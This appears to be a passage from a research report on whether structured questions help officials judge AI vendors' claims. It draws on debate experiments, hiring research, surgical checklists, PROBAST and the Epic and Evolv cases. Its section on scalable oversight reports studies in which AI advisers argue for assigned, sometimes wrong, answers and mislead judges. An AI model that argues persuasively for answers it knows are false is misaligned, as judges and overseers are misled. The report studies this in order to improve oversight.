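The power to fine employers achieved little in New York, where the city rarely noticed violations. The Dutch auditors could not fine anyone, but still found serious faults in six of nine systems. The comparison is rough because the Dutch audited public agencies, while New York regulates private companies, which have more to lose from a bad result. But it suggests that regulators should put more effort into checking answers before they ask for larger fines.

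Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Under Local Law 144, the employer does both. The auditor must be independent but may still hope for another contract. A randomised trial in India found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. Insurance examiners don't depend on the insurer for their next job, so any checks they do make should be more trustworthy.

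Regulators and auditors who can demand proof wouldn't need to check every answer. Suppose an insurer would gain $50,000 by hiding a bad test result, but would lose $1 million in fines and extra supervision if an examiner found out. If examiners recheck one answer in 100, hiding the result costs the insurer $10,000 on average, so lying is profitable. If they recheck one in ten, the average cost rises to $100,000 and lying loses money. Examiners have to choose the answers at random and without warning, because an insurer that knows which ones will be checked can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest.

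## Trials of structured questioning in AI and other fields

No published study seems to have tested whether officials or lay people judge AI products better with a question protocol than without one. Neither the experiment with AI accuracy labels nor the experiments on judges' scientific reasoning compared people who had a list of questions with people who didn't.

Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose officials pick the better of two products 60 percent of the time without a protocol and 70 percent of the time with one. Researchers would need about 350 choices from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Seventy officials in total could supply these by making ten choices each, though researchers may need somewhat more officials because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Finding products whose quality somebody has already measured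 would be harder.

### People checking an AI model's answers

The closest existing trials are two studies of answers from AI models, reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. In the second study, everyone could check the model's answers online, and one group also got structured guidance for doing so.

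Neither method gave an overall advantage. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, but those were only a quarter of the total. A ten-point gain on them would add 2.5 points overall, and a loss of just over three points on the other questions would cancel it. In the second study, both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

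The guidance came from the model that participants were checking, as if a vendor had written the city's questions. An independent list might do better, but it would still have to beat always believing the model, which was right 75 percent of the time. Similarly, in a market where most products work, a buyer's questions would have to beat accepting every product.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment, with more optimistic results, in which people questioned a model freely. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to answer correctly. They may have kept talking because the question was hard, so this doesn't show that the extra questions made their answers worse. But it also doesn't support the idea that asking more questions is enough to find the truth.

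### One adviser or two

Other experiments study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less-informed judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can typically question the adviser, much as an official questions a vendor.

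In an early study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked human judges about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The judges answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two who argued against each other. Questioning a single adviser therefore helped in this study, even though the adviser was so often wrong. One likely reason is that the advisers could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The judges had also been trained, and the researchers kept only 21 of the original 30.

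The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, this time with AI models as judges. The judges became more accurate when they heard from two advisers but less accurate when they heard from only one. If the same holds for people, a more persuasive sales team makes a vendor's answers less useful to a city that hears only from that vendor.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. The judges did better on all nine when two advisers debated than when a single adviser made the case. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see, and otherwise made little or no difference.

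In one version, the single adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to a vendor's position. The judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their being convinced was little or no evidence that the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Two later studies again used human judges, under harder conditions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half of them sceptical of mainstream science, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar technologies. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

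| Study | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% (60% without help) | 88% (60% without help) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% (61% beforehand) | 70% (63% beforehand) |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% (51% beforehand) | 58% (41% beforehand) |

Two opposed advisers helped people in all three studies, while a single adviser helped only in the first. The gains were modest in the later studies. Participants in the last study chose between two statements, so 58 percent accuracy is only eight points better than random guessing.

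In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser could also easily mislead people. Of those who started with the right answer, 51 percent switched to the wrong one when the adviser argued for it, while 75 percent of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one when the adviser argued for that. A correct adviser was only about 1.5 times as likely to change someone's mind as an incorrect one.

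*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that people make many of their errors with a single adviser because the adviser obscures relevant evidence. An opponent, such as the other side in court, has a reason to point to that evidence. A city could get some of the same benefit by letting two competing vendors criticise each other's test results. In the experiments, however, there was always one right answer and one adviser defending it. Two vendors might both have bad products, and neither would want to mention a weakness they share.

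A city might also consider using an AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues tested several models weaker than the debaters in this role. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but most models gained little when they judged without an assigned belief, and some did worse. Stronger models now available may make better judges.

Combining several people's judgments worked better. The accuracy of participants' pooled separate votes, weighted by confidence, rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

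### Structured job interviews

An employer interviewing a job candidate is in much the same position as an official questioning a vendor. The candidate wants the job, knows more than the interviewer about their own abilities, and can rehearse. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by a set method, while in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever seems useful at the time.

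*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Ratings from structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later performance, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who interviews two candidates and hires the one with the higher rating will pick the better worker about 64 percent of the time with structured interviews and 56 percent with unstructured ones.

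That is much better than a coin toss, but more than a third of the choices are still wrong. The results also vary a lot between workplaces. Based on the figures in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, structured interviews have a correlation below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten, where they do no better than the average unstructured interview.

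The older estimates were 0.51 and 0.38. Earlier researchers had adjusted too heavily for applicants who weren't hired, whose job performance employers couldn't observe. Correcting this lowered both figures but widened the gap between them, so structure now looks more important than before.

Structure probably helps partly because, when every candidate gets the same questions, differences between their answers are more likely to come from the candidates themselves. An interviewer who improvises may ask a favoured candidate about her successes and another about his mistakes.

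Anchored scoring means giving interviewers a sample answer for each score. For the question "How often does your product miss a derelict building?", a city could use anchors like these:

| Score | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Very rarely" |
| 3 | "It misses 20 percent", with no account of the test |
| 5 | "It missed 20 of 100 in another city's trial", with the report attached |

Without the anchors, one reader might reward the confidence of the first answer and another might penalise its vagueness.

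Independent ratings are scores that each interviewer writes down before hearing anyone else's. This stops the first or most senior speaker from influencing the rest, and averaging the scores cancels out some individual errors. In at least one US city, purchasing staff already score vendors separately before they meet. Such a panel also needs anchors, or one person's 12 out of 15 may mean the same as another's 8.

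The interview figures come from comparing different studies, and no one assigned employers to a method at random, so employers who structure their interviews may also choose better questions. An interview also lets the employer observe the person who will do the job, while a city usually meets a salesperson, whose good answers may mostly reflect skill at selling.

### Surgical checklists

The best-known success for a short list comes from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted a 19-item checklist, and found that deaths fell by almost half. At three points during an operation, the team confirmed aloud that it had completed steps such as marking the surgical site, giving antibiotics and counting the sponges.

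Many hospitals then adopted the checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, and Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the results before and after. They found no significant change in deaths or complications:

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
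| Size | 7,688 patients | 101 hospitals, 215,711 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| How hospitals introduced it | A local leader, training, and a report on each hospital's weaknesses | Public reporting of use, with no required team training |

The Ontario result is compatible with effects ranging from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so the checklist may still be useful. But the result rules out anything like the halving in the first study.

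One explanation is that Ontario's staff often ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, perhaps partly because teams skip steps in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

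How hospitals introduced the list may also matter. In the first study, each hospital had a committed local leader and management support. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran training or educational programmes, but the content varied.

The first study's results may also be less impressive than they look, because it had no control group and staff may have worked more carefully knowing that researchers were watching. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. In the first study's four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a change that could have been due to chance. Complications did fall significantly in those hospitals, however, and Ontario's administrative records may have omitted some complications that a trained observer would have caught.

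In Longwoods, doctors who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results elsewhere. The checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly, but less than the first study suggested.

Cities that make a form compulsory should take note of Ontario. A rule can ensure that everyone completes the form, but the benefit comes from what people do because of it. The surgical checklist also reminds teams of what they already know how to do. Zick and colleagues make the same point about pilots' checklists, which would not enable a passenger to fly the plane.

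### What officials usually lack

None of these studies isolates what makes structure work. Still, structure seems to help most when the people using it can recognise a good answer, score it against examples, and learn how their decisions turned out.

Questioners in these settings differ in what they know and how they can check the answers. A nurse knows whether the sponge count is complete, and a manager interviewing an engineer usually knows something about engineering. The judges in the science-fiction experiment didn't know the stories, but they had verified quotes and an opponent to challenge each claim. City buyers generally have neither subject knowledge nor an opponent to challenge claims. Trial judges do have opposing sides to challenge claims, although few judges could explain what an error rate means. Insurance examiners have no such opponent, but they can demand records and ask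 a specialist to read them.

Officials also seldom have examples to score against. Buyers don't receive the rubric that Kuehnert and colleagues applied to vendors' FactSheets. Sacramento County's sample gives vendors one fairly good set of answers, but a buyer would also need to see a bad answer and a mediocre one. This gap is the easiest to fill, because one expert could write the examples and hundreds of cities could use them.

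Learning from outcomes is harder. In the eight-hospital study, a full-time data collector at each site helped record patients' outcomes for up to 30 days, and before introducing the checklist, local leaders learned where their hospital was falling short. An employer sees how new staff perform and can drop interview questions that don't predict performance.

Cities buy such software too rarely to learn much this way. Johnson and colleagues also found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use AI systems behind a vendor's paywall, so any feedback came after the decision to buy. Even then, a city won't know that the derelict-building software has missed a house unless an inspector happens to visit it. Judges get even less feedback, because trials rarely establish whether the AI evidence a judge admitted was right. Insurance examiners are better placed, since they can return to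 the same company and compare its earlier answers with its claims records.

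## Which questions predict how well a system performs

No published study seems to have tested whether answers on the forms that cities and insurance regulators use predict how well a system performs. Medical researchers have run this kind of test on models that predict illness. They score each model on a list of questions and check whether models with higher scores do better on new patients. They can do this because developers publish papers about their models and other researchers then test those models elsewhere.

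A typical model estimates a patient's risk of stroke from facts such as age and blood pressure. Most of the models in these studies are older statistical formulas, simpler than the derelict-building software and far simpler than a chatbot. The raters also worked from published papers instead of answers a vendor wrote to win a sale.

### Twenty questions, then six

PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, is a list of 20 questions published in 2019. A rater reads the paper describing a model and answers questions about the patients, the predictors (the facts used to make predictions), the outcome, and the analysis. "Yes" is always the good answer. A "no" suggests that the reported performance may be misleading, usually because it is overstated. If any of the four areas has a high risk of bias, so does the model as a whole.

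The full list can take an hour and requires knowledge of both medicine and statistics. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, therefore chose six items that they expected to matter most and that a trained research assistant could apply in about 15 minutes:

| Item | Question in plain words | Why a bad answer matters |
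|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Did the developers define and measure the outcome properly? | If hospitals define a stroke differently, the model learns a muddle |
| Events per variable | Were there enough cases for the number of predictors? | With 50 deaths and 25 predictors, some will seem useful by luck |
| Continuous predictors | Did they keep measurements such as age as numbers? | Splitting patients at 65 treats a 66-year-old like a 90-year-old |
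| Missing data | Did they deal sensibly with incomplete records? | Dropping those patients may remove the sickest |
| Univariable analysis | Did they avoid choosing predictors by testing each one alone? | One that looks useless alone may help in combination |
| Correction for overfitting | Did they allow for the model fitting its own data too closely? | It may have learned quirks of those patients |

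A model gets one point for each item its developers got wrong, and a single point makes it high risk. The researchers waived the last two items when the developers had many cases, since those mistakes then do little harm.

The full list rated 98 of 102 models as high risk. The short list gave the same rating to 96 of those and to none of the other four, so the two lists agreed on 100 models. That is only slightly better than calling every model high risk, which would have matched the full list on 98. Still, the result suggests that the other 14 questions add little to the overall rating.

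### How far performance fell on new patients

Both main studies measure discrimination, which here means how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. They use the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a patient who later had a stroke got a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Because 0.5 is worthless, the researchers count only the part above it:

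percentage change = 100 × (AUC on new patients − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

A coin toss has an AUC of 0.50, so a fall in AUC from 0.70 to 0.60 reduces a model's advantage over chance from 0.20 to 0.10, a change of −50 percent.

Venema and colleagues' research assistants applied the six items to 556 models for heart disease and stroke, published between 1990 and 2015. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues applied the full PROBAST to ten studies describing 18 models that predict how patients recover from brain injuries (*Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, 2022).

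| | Low-risk models | High-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke: tests on new patients | 28 | 1,113 |
| Heart disease and stroke: median change | −0.9% | −11.7% |
| Brain injury: tests on new patients | 139 | 45 |
| Brain injury: median change | +8% | −18% |
| Brain injury: median original AUC | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Brain injury: median AUC on new patients | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In the heart study, an original AUC of 0.80 would typically fall to about 0.765 for a high-risk model and about 0.797 for a low-risk one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as sample size and how similar the new patients were, at 17 percentage points with a plausible range of 6 to 28. So the answers have some predictive value, but the typical difference is modest.

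In a quarter of the tests of high-risk models, the model lost at least a third of its discrimination, and in another quarter it did slightly better than in the original study. A bad rating therefore isn't enough to show that a model will fail, but it is a reason to ask for a local trial.

Among the brain-injury models, those rated high-risk had much better original results than those rated low-risk, but the two groups performed almost equally on new patients. The rating identified exaggerated claims but did little to identify the better models. A buyer would have gained nothing by choosing the model with the highest advertised AUC.

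That study is small, and its low-risk group contains only four models from two studies. One model family, IMPACT, accounts for 127 of the 139 tests in that group. Ewout Steyerberg, who co-wrote both PROBAST studies, also helped build all four models. The models from three of the six high-risk studies were built for intensive-care patients in general. Those patients vary more in how ill they are than brain-injury patients do, which makes them easier to tell apart, so the models might have lost discrimination on brain-injury patients even if their developers had made no mistakes.

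AUC also leaves out calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, the patients' order and the AUC would stay the same, but the inflated predictions could send many people for treatment they don't need. Both groups of researchers wanted to examine calibration, but too few papers reported it in a usable form.

#### When nearly every model fails

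In the heart study, 95 percent of the models were high risk and only 20 were low risk. If a hospital chose ten at random to compare, the chance that none was low risk would be 69 percent. In that case, the rating would not help the hospital choose between them.

Counting the failed items is more useful. Among high-risk models, those with fewer points generally lost less discrimination. Venema and colleagues suggest that an intermediate category might be worth trying. A city could do the same with its own form, by recording how many answers were poor instead of failing every vendor with one poor answer. (An answer that shows the product is dangerous should still rule it out.)

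### Which items carried the signal

Almost all of the high ratings came from the analysis questions, which cover topics such as sample size, missing data and overfitting. The questions about patients, predictors and outcomes contributed little. Of the first 102 models, only 4 percent failed the short form's item on outcome assessment, while between 39 and 77 percent failed each of the other five items. In the brain-injury study, the high ratings came from inadequate sample sizes, poor handling of missing data, and weak or absent checks for overfitting.

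These three items probably predict performance, but the main results are for the overall rating, so they don't show how much each item contributed. Venema and colleagues also chose their six items by expert judgment. A common failure isn't necessarily the one that hurts performance, since careless developers may make several mistakes at once.

Two other facts predicted a model's performance: how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, and the model's age. An official could ask about both without knowing any statistics. The median loss in performance was 8 percent when the patients were similar and 17 percent when they were not. Each year between the model's development and the test added about 1.2 percentage points to the loss, so a ten-year gap would add about 12 if the effect were steady, which is close to the difference between high-risk and low-risk models.

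A city could therefore ask a vendor, "Where and when did you collect your photographs?" Old photographs from a very different city are a good reason to expect worse results.

### Whether a non-expert could apply the items

It is encouraging that the research assistants in the heart study had no doctoral-level training in medicine or statistics. But they had been trained in the task, they had written rules that experts had already clarified, and two people rated each of the first 40 models as a check. An official with only the six questions and a few hours would be much less prepared.

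The raters also had published papers to read, but vendors' forms rarely contain enough detail to answer such questions. None of the 39 vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study of FactSheets described its testing fully, so a rater would have had to mark most of the items "unclear".

Even experts can apply PROBAST inconsistently. When two reviewers applied the full tool to the first 102 models, they gave the same overall rating 90 percent of the time, but they would have agreed on about 85 percent by chance because almost every model was rated high risk. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.33 for the overall rating and ranged from −0.05 to 0.88 for individual items.

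*Systematic metareview of prediction studies* (2023), a review of 139 earlier reviews, found even less agreement, with kappas of 0.04 to 0.26 for the four areas. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost all the ratings are the same, but these are poor figures for a list that specialists wrote for other specialists. Raters agree more when they decide in advance how to treat borderline cases. City staff could do this by scoring two or three old submissions together before scoring new ones separately.

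### The 2025 update for AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original list with one that covers both traditional statistical models and machine learning in healthcare. The new list has 34 questions, 16 about how the model was built and 18 about how it was tested.

Rating a model's development separately from its testing is an improvement. A rater can now say that developers built a model badly but that a later test of it was sound, in which case the buyer can trust the disappointing result. A rater can also say the reverse. This matters because inflated claims and poor models turned out to be different problems in the brain-injury results.

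Several of the testing questions would suit AI outside medicine:

- **Did anyone test the model on data it hadn't learned from?** A model can do well on familiar cases by remembering them.
- **Did the developers prevent data leakage?** Leakage happens when information from the test gets into the training data. If two photographs of the same derelict house are in different sets, the software may recognise the house.
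- **Did the test keep the real proportions of cases?** An equal mix of derelict and sound buildings would flatter the software.

Moons and colleagues want regulators, policymakers and healthcare staff to use the list, including before they buy a model, but using it takes expertise. For example, a rater has to judge whether developers handled "class imbalance" correctly. A "no" means only that there may be a problem, so the rater must also decide whether it is serious enough to count against the whole area, and raters may disagree.

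The questions come from a three-round survey of specialists and other interested groups. The last round had 131 respondents, and the team generally kept a question if at least 80 percent agreed with it. That is a sensible way to write a list, but it doesn't show that the answers predict performance. Testing that would require repeating the heart study with the new questions and newer models.

Missing information may be a bigger obstacle. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the old PROBAST partly because many papers said nothing about matters such as leakage. Ratings from the new list would mostly have reflected what developers had failed to report.

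#### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Some of the items make little sense for a chatbot built on a large language model. Neither the developer nor the vendor could give a useful answer about events per variable, because the developer didn't choose a list of predictors and count the outcomes, such as deaths, for each, and the vendor may know nothing about the training data.

Leakage still matters, perhaps more than before, because a language model learns from a huge amount of text, which may include a public test's questions and answers. A city could ask whether the vendor wrote new test questions and kept them private. This is a sensible adaptation of the PROBAST+AI question, but neither the heart study nor the brain-injury study can show how well the answer would predict a chatbot's performance.

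### Is there an independent study?

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, started with 100 commercial AI products for radiology that vendors could legally sell in Europe. They searched for peer-reviewed studies of each product and counted a paper as independent if the vendor had not helped write or fund it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the survey with 173 products, and Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, examined a narrower group.

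| Survey | Evidence up to | Products | Products with a peer-reviewed study | Papers independent of the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | May 2020 | 100 | 36% | 116 of 237 (49%) |
| 2025 | March 2023 | 173 | 66% | 188 of 421 newer papers (45%) |
| 2026, lung screening only | January 2025 | 16 | 63% | 27 of 60 (45%) |

The amount of evidence grew quickly, but the independent share did not. (The fall from 49 to 45 percent could easily be chance.)

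All these products had the CE mark that European law requires, so vendors would have answered yes to "Is your product certified?" for all 100 products in the first survey, including the 64 with no published evidence. About a third of the products were in the lowest risk class, in which vendors certify their own products. Regulators may have seen unpublished evidence for the others, but hospitals couldn't read it.

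"Is there an independent study?" is a better question because vendors' honest answers differ. In 2023, at least a third of the products had no independent study. The true figure was probably higher, since the surveys count independence by paper and many products had only a few papers. If each paper had a 45 percent chance of being independent, a product with three papers would have an 83 percent chance of having at least one independent study. In practice that chance would be lower, because a vendor that pays for one study of its product may well pay for the next.

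However, none of the surveys tested whether products with independent studies work better, so they don't provide a likelihood ratio for the answer. A "no" may only mean the product is new. Of the 85 products in both of the first two surveys, 39 percent had published evidence in 2020 and 81 percent had it by 2023. A missing study is therefore more worrying for a product that has been on sale for five years than for a new one.

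A "yes" isn't enough either, because an independent study can find that a product works badly. The buyer should ask for the paper and check four things:

1. Who wrote it and who paid for it?
2. Which version did they test?
3. Where did the data come from?
4. How many cases did the product get wrong?

A non-technical official can usually find the answers to the first three questions. The fourth may need an expert, though a count of missed cases is often enough to start with.

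The official should also ask what the study measured. Most of the radiology papers tested how accurately software read scans, and far fewer examined whether it changed doctors' decisions or helped patients. Only four of the 60 lung-screening studies tested the AI prospectively, on new cases as they came in, and none measured what happened to patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports an analysis of devices cleared in the United States up to December 2025, which found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

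A city has the same problem if its software recognises derelict buildings very accurately in photographs but sends inspectors only to buildings they already knew about. Vendors will find "What changed for the customers who used it?" harder to answer than "How accurate is it?", and few will have a good answer yet.

Most radiology products do one narrow job, so a study from two years ago may still be useful if the product hasn't changed. Developers replace general-purpose models so often that a peer-reviewed paper may describe one that the vendor no longer uses. For products built on these models, a recent test by a customer may be more useful than an older paper in a good journal.

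### What cyber insurers learn from claims

Companies that want cyber insurance usually fill in a questionnaire about their security. Some later suffer an attack and make a claim, so the industry can compare answers with outcomes. For its 2023 study *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, matched hundreds of questionnaires from American and Canadian organisations with its claims records.

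The strongest predictor was automated hardening, which uses software to tighten computers' settings and turn off unneeded features. Organisations that reported using it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Fixing serious software flaws within a week roughly halved the risk.

Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, benefited organisations only if they used it everywhere that mattered, including for all remote access and administrators' accounts. Even then, they were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. "Do you use multifactor authentication?" is a poor question because a company that uses it for one system can truthfully say yes. "Which accounts can someone open without it?" is much better. For the same reason, a city should replace "Do you test for bias?" with "Which groups have you not tested?"

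Marsh sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it benefits if clients believe that its questionnaire matters and that they should spend more on security. The study also can't show that hardening prevented the attacks, because a company that hardens its computers probably has a capable security team that does many other things well. This second problem matters less to an official choosing a vendor, since a question can be useful even if it only identifies competent companies.

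Applicants for insurance also have a stronger reason to be truthful than most AI vendors do, because they can lose their coverage over a false answer, and a vendor that writes "high accuracy" on a city's form seldom risks anything comparable. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had claimed to use multifactor authentication but used it only to protect its firewall.

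### The evidence for each type of question

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that the answers to a question predict later performance or harm. A question with no such evidence can still be worth asking, for example to create a written record.

| Type of question | Evidence that the answer predicts anything | Strength | Does it hold for general-purpose AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** "Do you have a policy on bias?" | No study found a link with performance | None | Unknown |
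| **Process:** "How did you check for overfitting?" or "Which accounts lack multifactor authentication?" | Models with poor methods lost more discrimination on new patients; some security practices went with fewer cyber incidents | Moderate for spotting inflated claims, weak for finding the best product | Uncertain: the medical evidence is from older statistical models, and the cyber evidence is about companies |
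| **Data:** "Where and when did you collect it, and how many cases were there?" | Models lost more on dissimilar patients and as they aged; small samples contributed to high-risk ratings | Moderate | Similarity and age probably still matter, but events per variable doesn't transfer; the evidence is from older statistical models |
| **Performance:** "How accurate was it in your own tests?" | High-risk brain-injury models advertised better results than low-risk ones but did about equally well on new patients | Weak, and a warning against ranking products by their makers' figures | Probably the same warning applies, but the evidence is from 18 older statistical models |
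| **Independent test:** "Who else has tested it, and what did they find?" | Many radiology products have no independent study, so answers differ; nobody has compared the performance of products with and without one | Weak for whether a study exists; a good result on similar data is direct evidence about the version tested | Yes, if the test covers the current version and the buyer's task |
| **Track record:** "Which customers use it, and what has gone wrong?" | No study compared AI vendors' answers with later performance | None yet, though a customer's measured results would be direct evidence | Unknown, and frequent updates can make past results out of date |

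## Known failures checked against the questions

Epic Systems, Evolv Technologies and Pieces Technologies each sold AI products with claims that others later disputed. Amsterdam built its own algorithm, reviewed it with unusual care, and abandoned it after a pilot. Enough is known about all four cases to work out which questions would have helped beforehand.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

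University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63, which is at most half of its advertised advantage over chance (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

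The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified cases from billing codes. Hospitals use these codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when an illness began.

Timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score jumps at 12:15. The doctor learns nothing new from the score, but an analysis that only checks whether the score was ever high would count this as a success. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency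 departments. The model caught 14.7 percent of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Nobody seems to have documented what hospitals asked Epic before they adopted the model. Two questions would have revealed the problem:

- How did you decide which patients had sepsis, and when it began?
- How often did the model raise the alarm before a doctor had started treatment?

An administrator could ask both and show the answers to any doctor who treats sepsis. But the administrator couldn't have predicted the AUC of 0.63 from the answers. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital had to test the model on its own patients to find out where in that range its result would fall.

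### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading customers by claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools had the scanners.

School districts differed a lot in how they checked these claims. The local radio station WIBX reported that the school board in Utica, New York, approved the purchase after hearing at a meeting that the system would stop all weapons. The system cost $3.7 million. Seven months later, a student carried a large knife past a scanner and stabbed another student, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*.

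Officials in Louisville, Kentucky, chose Evolv's scanners after the Utica stabbing. Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) reports that the district's chief of staff asked an Evolv saleswoman for material for a proposal to the school board, including a section on the product's limitations. When a board member said there was little or no research on the scanners, the saleswoman sent company blog posts and mentioned a federal anti-terrorism designation. The government grants that designation after reviewing information the company submits, and it doesn't mean the government has tested the product.

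The school district in Charlotte, North Carolina, asked better questions in January 2022, when its purchasing agent sent a list to Spartanburg, a South Carolina district that had used the scanners since 2019. Vice's *'The Least Safe Day'* (2022) reports the answers, taken from the Charlotte district's emails. Spartanburg's scanners had never found a weapon. Staff normally set the sensitivity to level C, but in a test they had to raise it to level D to detect a Glock pistol. Even at the lower setting, they had to search about a quarter of students by hand.

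The agent passed this on to the district's police chief and chief operations officer. The contract was nearly final by then, and the district went ahead, paying $4.9 million to cover 21 high schools. In May a principal complained that binders and notebooks were setting off the alarm for almost every child. The questions had worked, but they were asked too late, and nobody had decided in advance which answers would stop the purchase.

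#### A test that wasn't independent

The question "Has anyone independent tested it?" would have failed here, because Evolv would have said yes. It advertised a report by a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

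NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. The 25-page public version made the scanners look fairly good, but a 52-page version that became public by mistake showed that they had detected only 58 percent of knives. The BBC reports that they missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs, or ten. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent, but even 25 percent is high for a school that expects to stop knives.

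A buyer should therefore ask who designed, paid for and edited the test, and get the full report directly from the tester. Asking "Where did you test it?" would also have helped, because the test took place at a stadium, where few people carry laptops and binders.

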